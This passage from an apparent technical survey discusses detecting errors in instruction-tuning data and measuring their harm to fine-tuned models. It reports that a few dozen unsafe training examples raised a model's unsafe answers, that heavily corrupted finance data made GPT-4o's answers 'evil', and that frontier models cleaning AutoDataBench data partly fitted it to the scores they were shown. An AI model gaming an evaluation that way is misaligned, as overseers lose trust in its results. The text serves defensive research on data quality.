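The drop in F1 from 0.92 to 0.86 is almost entirely due to the random sample's lower error rate. Both sets contain the same 132 correct examples, of which SALUS wrongly flags 15. The larger set has 166 errors and the random sample has 68, so those 15 false alarms lower precision more in the sample. Flagging everything would give an F1 of 0.72 on the larger set and 0.51 on the sample.

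The 98 additional errors came from corrections that BIRD's makers had published. SALUS found 94% of them, compared with 91% of the errors in the random sample. In this test, the errors that BIRD's makers had noticed were only slightly easier to detect than those in the random sample. But the makers had changed only 21 of the 68 erroneous examples in the random sample, so their corrections are a poor guide to how many errors remain.

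High error rates also raise the precision of other detectors for this kind of data. SAR-Agent, a language model that runs its own test queries, has a precision of 83% on one part of BIRD and 89% on a related benchmark, according to *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*. The paper also reports errors in 53% and 63% of the examples in these sets, which is the precision a detector would get by flagging every example. In the tests by Zhou and colleagues, SAR-Agent wrongly flagged 25 of the 132 correct examples.

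Most instruction-tuning datasets probably have far fewer errors. If SALUS kept its catch and false-alarm rates on a dataset with 5% errors, about 30% of the instances it flagged would contain errors. For SAR-Agent, the figure would be about 19%. Either would still save a lot of reading compared with checking instances at random.

SALUS also depends on answers that a program can compare. For converted tasks with short answers, several models could answer each prompt, and a program could flag recorded outputs that differ from most of the models' answers. This would not work for essays, because two good essays rarely match. A fault in the prompt could also mislead all the models in the same way. When databases contradicted themselves, SALUS found only four of seven errors, because all four models relied on the same faulty data.

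## Testing detectors by what errors do to the trained model

Average precision counts every marked error equally, so a detector can score well by finding easy errors that do no harm to the trained model while missing harmful ones that are harder to find. Researchers can measure the harm by comparing a model trained on the faulty data with one trained on a corrected version.

### Donkii's experiment and the T0 model

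Weber-Genzel and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment of this kind with a 3-billion-parameter version of T5. They combined the 17 faulty tasks of SNI-Donkii with 100 other tasks from Super-Natural Instructions, which gave 6,985 instances, about 8% of them errors. For the comparison model, they replaced every faulty instance with a corrected one from the same task. After 30 epochs of training, they tested both models on tasks not in the training data.

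The model trained on corrected data scored 35.9 on RougeL, which compares an output with a reference answer by the longest sequence of words they share. The model trained with errors scored 35.7, and the gap could easily be due to chance. The second model even gave correct answers to prompts that had wrong answers in its training data, though the paper does not report how often.

The published T0 model, by contrast, did learn the errors in its training data. One template had only empty outputs in training, and the model always gives an empty answer to it. The version that Weber-Genzel and colleagues tested also has 3 billion parameters, so model size does not explain the difference.

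Consistency probably explains much of it. Training moves a model's probabilities towards the shares of the outputs it has seen for similar prompts. If a random share $e$ of the answers in a yes/no task is wrong, the right answer ends up with a probability of about $1-e$. A model that gives its most probable answer is then still right as long as $e$ is below 0.5. With $k$ possible answers and errors spread evenly over the wrong ones, the limit is higher:

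$$1-e > \frac{e}{k-1} \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad e < \frac{k-1}{k}$$

For four answers, the limit is 75%. The error rate among similar prompts matters, not the rate in the whole dataset. For T0's template, the rate among similar prompts was 100%.

On average, errors made up more than half of the instances in Donkii's 17 faulty tasks, so some of those tasks may well have taught the model a wrong rule. The RougeL score would hardly reflect this, because the test contained none of those tasks. T0, by contrast, was prompted with the faulty template itself. A fairer test of harm would also include new instances of the faulty tasks.

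### Wrong outputs and untidy prompts

*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) tests the majority argument directly. The researchers reversed 20% to 40% of the labels in a set of Yelp reviews, fine-tuned three models, and measured their accuracy on clean reviews.

| Model | No errors | 20% reversed | 30% reversed | 40% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 91.3 | 90.7 | 88.8 | 75.5 |
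| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 94.4 | 90.7 | 81.6 | 57.7 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 94.1 | 91.6 | 95.1 | 85.1 |

The models lose little at 20%, as the argument predicts, but a lot at 40%, even though most labels are still right. Between those two rates, the lead of right labels over wrong ones, $1-2e$, falls from 60 percentage points to 20. No two reviews are alike, so a model has to infer the rule from limited evidence and can easily miss a small lead. Llama-2's rise at 30% is probably due to chance, which suggests that single results can be off by several points.

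In the same study, typing errors in the prompts had almost no effect on the models' scores. The researchers put errors into about 10% of the words in the affected reviews. With 40% of the reviews affected, Qwen2 still scored 94.2. On question answering, it scored slightly higher with typing errors than without them. This may be partly because the models were trained to predict only the output, so they never learned to produce the misspelled text.

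In *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025) damaged up to 100% of the instructions in a mixture of 122,806 instances. They deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled words, so that "Translate the sentence into French" might become "Translate sentence French". They left the separate inputs and the outputs intact. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Llama-3.1 70B scored 78.1 after training on the original instructions and 78.6 when every instruction was damaged. In another experiment, shuffling all the words of every instruction did not lower a smaller Llama model's scores on reasoning or school mathematics. The model could often infer the task from the input and the output.

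These two studies are relevant to Donkii's rule of judging only the output, because they suggest that clumsy wording in a prompt does very little harm. They do not establish whether the same is true of underspecified prompts, since neither study systematically removed the passage or figures that an answer depends on.

### The claim that 10% is too much

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, reach a more alarming conclusion. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples at a time about code, finance, health or law, with between 10% and 90% of the answers incorrect. They conclude that even 10% causes a dramatic drop in both performance and safety. Their own account of the results, however, calls the effects of 10% to 25% insignificant, and their tables agree with that account. These are a language model's ratings of about 100 answers on finance, after training with obviously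 wrong advice:

| Incorrect training data | Excellent | Good | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without fine-tuning | 89 | 8 | 0 |
| 10% | 16 | 83 | 0 |
| 25% | 14 | 81 | 0 |
| 50% | 17 | 70 | 10 |
| 75% | 6 | 34 | 51 |
| 90% | 2 | 10 | 72 |

The real drop at 10% is from "excellent" to "good". The errors probably did not cause it, because the number of excellent answers is about the same at 10%, 25% and 50%. Fine-tuning itself may have changed the answers, for example by making them shorter. Ouyang and colleagues cannot rule this out, because they did not fine-tune a model on correct answers only. Their "100% correct" result comes from the original GPT-4o.

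Incorrect data also harmed the model's general character only at high error rates. On questions unrelated to finance, the judge rated no answers as evil when up to 50% of the data was incorrect. At 90%, it rated 23% of answers as evil with obvious errors and 39% with subtle ones.

### How fewer than 1% can matter

Far fewer bad examples can do harm if they all teach the same thing. In DATE-LM, Jiao and colleagues found that adding 66 of their unsafe examples to the ordinary training conversations raised Llama 3.1 8B's share of fully unsafe answers to similar requests from 62% to 86%. Adding 97 examples from another source raised the share from 32% to 41%.

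The overall error rate was below 1%, but ordinary conversations contain few requests of this kind. Unsafe answers may have been most of the answers to similar prompts, just as empty outputs were most of the outputs for T0's template.

The studies differ in design as well as in the amount of bad data:

| Experiment | Damaged part | Do the errors follow a pattern? | Test prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
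| Weber-Genzel and colleagues, trained T5 | Mostly outputs | Often, within a task | Other tasks |
| Weber-Genzel and colleagues, published T0 | Outputs | Yes | The damaged template |
| *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* | Outputs or inputs | No | The same task |
| Alajrami and colleagues | Instructions | No | General benchmarks |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Outputs | Yes, bad advice | The same subject, and unrelated questions |
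| Jiao and colleagues | Outputs | Yes, unsafe answers | Similar requests |

Harm is clearest when the training outputs are wrong and the test prompts resemble those in the damaged examples. A test without such prompts can miss this harm.

### Scoring the cleaned dataset

AutoDataBench, by Yuan and colleagues, turns this kind of measurement into a benchmark for data cleaning. It gives a frontier model about 40,000 examples of tool use, each with a request, descriptions of the available tools and the correct calls. Seven hidden rules have damaged 42% of the examples, some more than once.

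| Rule | What it does | Times applied |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong type | Turns a number or a true/false value into text | 1,516 |
| Missing argument | Deletes a value from the call | 4,139 |
| Extra argument | Adds a parameter that belongs to another tool | 2,617 |
| Wrong function | Calls the most similar other tool | 3,132 |
| Wrong value | Uses a different value for the same parameter | 4,140 |
| Inconsistent description | Makes the tool's description contradict the call | 1,910 |
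| Mismatched request | Substitutes another request for the same function | 4,263 |

The tested model may discard examples, repair them or write new ones, and it submits up to 16,000 examples. A fixed procedure then fine-tunes Qwen2-1.5B on the submission and measures the accuracy of the fine-tuned model's tool calls on 2,000 clean examples. The tested model receives the score and can try again, up to 20 times.

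A random sample of the damaged data gives an accuracy of 70.5%, and a selection from the data before the damage gives 81.7%. Seven frontier models averaged between 80.8% and 82.0%. A useful way to read such results is the share of the lost accuracy that cleaning recovers:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{S_{\text{cleaned}} - S_{\text{random}}}{S_{\text{undamaged}} - S_{\text{random}}}$$

Here $S$ is the trained model's score. By this measure, the seven models recovered between 93% and 103%. They recovered only 41% to 84% on a separate tool-use benchmark whose scores they were not given, so part of their success came from fitting the data to the test.

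A recovery of 103% also shows that the score measures more than error detection, because the tested models could write new examples and change the mix of request types, while the undamaged reference was a single selection. In its best run, Kimi-3 first submitted a dataset that scored 68.1%, worse than the random sample, and reached 82.5% by its sixth evaluation. Someone cleaning a real dataset often has no clean test set that could provide this feedback.

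### Finding the examples behind a behaviour

Another approach, called data attribution, traces a model's behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and see whether the behaviour changes. Jiao and colleagues point out that even approximate versions of this method need hundreds of training runs, so most methods instead estimate an example's influence from gradients.

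DATE-LM judges these estimates by how well they work for tasks such as choosing training data, tracing facts and filtering unsafe examples. In one filtering test, the researchers removed the 30 examples that each method ranked as most unsafe and retrained the model. Removing the examples picked by LESS, a gradient-based method, made the model safer than removing those picked by strong baselines. The best safety classifier was better than LESS at finding unsafe examples on average, but LESS found more of them on one of the three unsafe datasets with the smaller models, so the safety gain is only weak evidence that LESS picked more harmful examples.

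In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) invented facts so that they could be certain which documents had taught a model each one. In their Controlled Attribution Benchmark, for example, a made-up function always returns the same made-up value. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on documents about these facts, asked the model about each fact in a new format, and checked whether an attribution method ranked the documents about that fact first.

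Repetition made the causes harder to find. TRAK, a well-known gradient method, found about 90% of the right documents when there was one per fact, but fewer than 10% when there were 50. When the researchers added irrelevant documents worded like the questions, TRAK found almost none of the right ones. A simple word search did well throughout, because the questions and the right documents shared unusual names.

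Part of the problem lies in the usual training loss, $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability of the correct token. Yu and colleagues compare it with the negative log-odds, $-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. The two gradients differ only by a factor:

$$\nabla\left(-\ln p\right) = (1-p)\,\nabla\left(-\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

Once a model has learned a fact and gives the decisive token a probability of 0.99, the factor (one minus that probability) is 0.01, so the token that taught the fact hardly counts. Averaging over the whole document weakens the signal further, just as averaging the probability over a long answer hides one wrong figure. In one difficult setting, a basic gradient method found 1% of the right documents. Using only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised this to 30%, using the log-odds alone raised it to 35%, and making both changes raised it to 100%.

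The result matters for errors that affect every example of a task. A model learns such errors well, which makes them harmful and hard to trace with standard methods. Removing one of 50 faulty examples would not reveal the cause either, because the model would still learn the same error from the other 49.

### Predicting a change of character

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes persona vectors, a technique that Anthropic introduced in 2025 and that can flag training examples before fine-tuning. Researchers collect a model's internal activations when it shows a character trait, such as flattery, and when it does not. The difference between the two averages is a direction $v$ that represents the trait.

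For each training example, they then compare the activations for the recorded output, $a_{\text{train}}$, with those for the original model's own answer, $a_{\text{orig}}$:

$$d = \frac{(a_{\text{train}} - a_{\text{orig}})\cdot v}{\lVert v\rVert}$$

A large $d$ means the example is likely to push the model towards the trait. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, flagging examples with a large $d$ catches some that filters based on language models miss. That would be useful for data such as the false facts used by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, which a safety classifier almost never flagged.

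The method covers only traits that someone has named. Training on a response that gives an average as 12.67 instead of 12.33 probably changes no trait, so a persona vector could be an excellent filter for harmful data and still score poorly on Donkii.

### Reading a score based on harm

Scoring a detector by the harm errors do to the trained model gives serious errors more weight. It also makes the score less sensitive to mistakes in which examples are marked as errors. In AutoDataBench, the rule for missing arguments sometimes deletes an optional argument, which may leave the call valid. A test on marked errors would penalise a detector for not flagging that example, but a test based on harm would not if training on the example leaves the model's score unchanged.

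The drawback is that the score does not show which errors a detector found. One detector might remove all the mismatched requests and another all the missing arguments, and the two trained models could score the same. In AutoDataBench, the rules that damaged each example are known, but the paper reports only the trained models' scores. It could also report the share of each type of error that remained in each submission.

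The result also depends on the training recipe and the test. Reversing the same 40% of labels lowered Qwen2's score by 37 points and Llama-2's by only 9. Some tests can barely show damage. Qwen-2.5 72B scores 85.7 on MMLU before instruction tuning and about 85.8 after it, so there is almost no gain for bad tuning data to erase. The amount of damage in the data matters too. Most of the benefit of Evian's filter disappeared when the researchers applied it to data they had not deliberately damaged.

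Chance differences between training runs can be as large as the differences between methods. When Jiao and colleagues chose 10,000 training examples at random three times, the resulting models scored 59.1, 59.6 and 60.1 on school mathematics. The model trained on the best selection method's examples scored 60.2. In AutoDataBench, Kimi-3's three attempts ranged from 79.7% to 82.5%, a wider range than that of the seven models' averages.

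Before comparing detectors this way, researchers should therefore check that correcting all the marked errors improves the model by clearly more than the variation between runs. Donkii's experiment would fail this check, because the entire gap was 0.2 points. If the data passes, they can remove the same number of instances for each detector, and the same number at random as a control, since a smaller dataset can itself change the score. Each version needs several training runs, and the test should include prompts from the damaged tasks.
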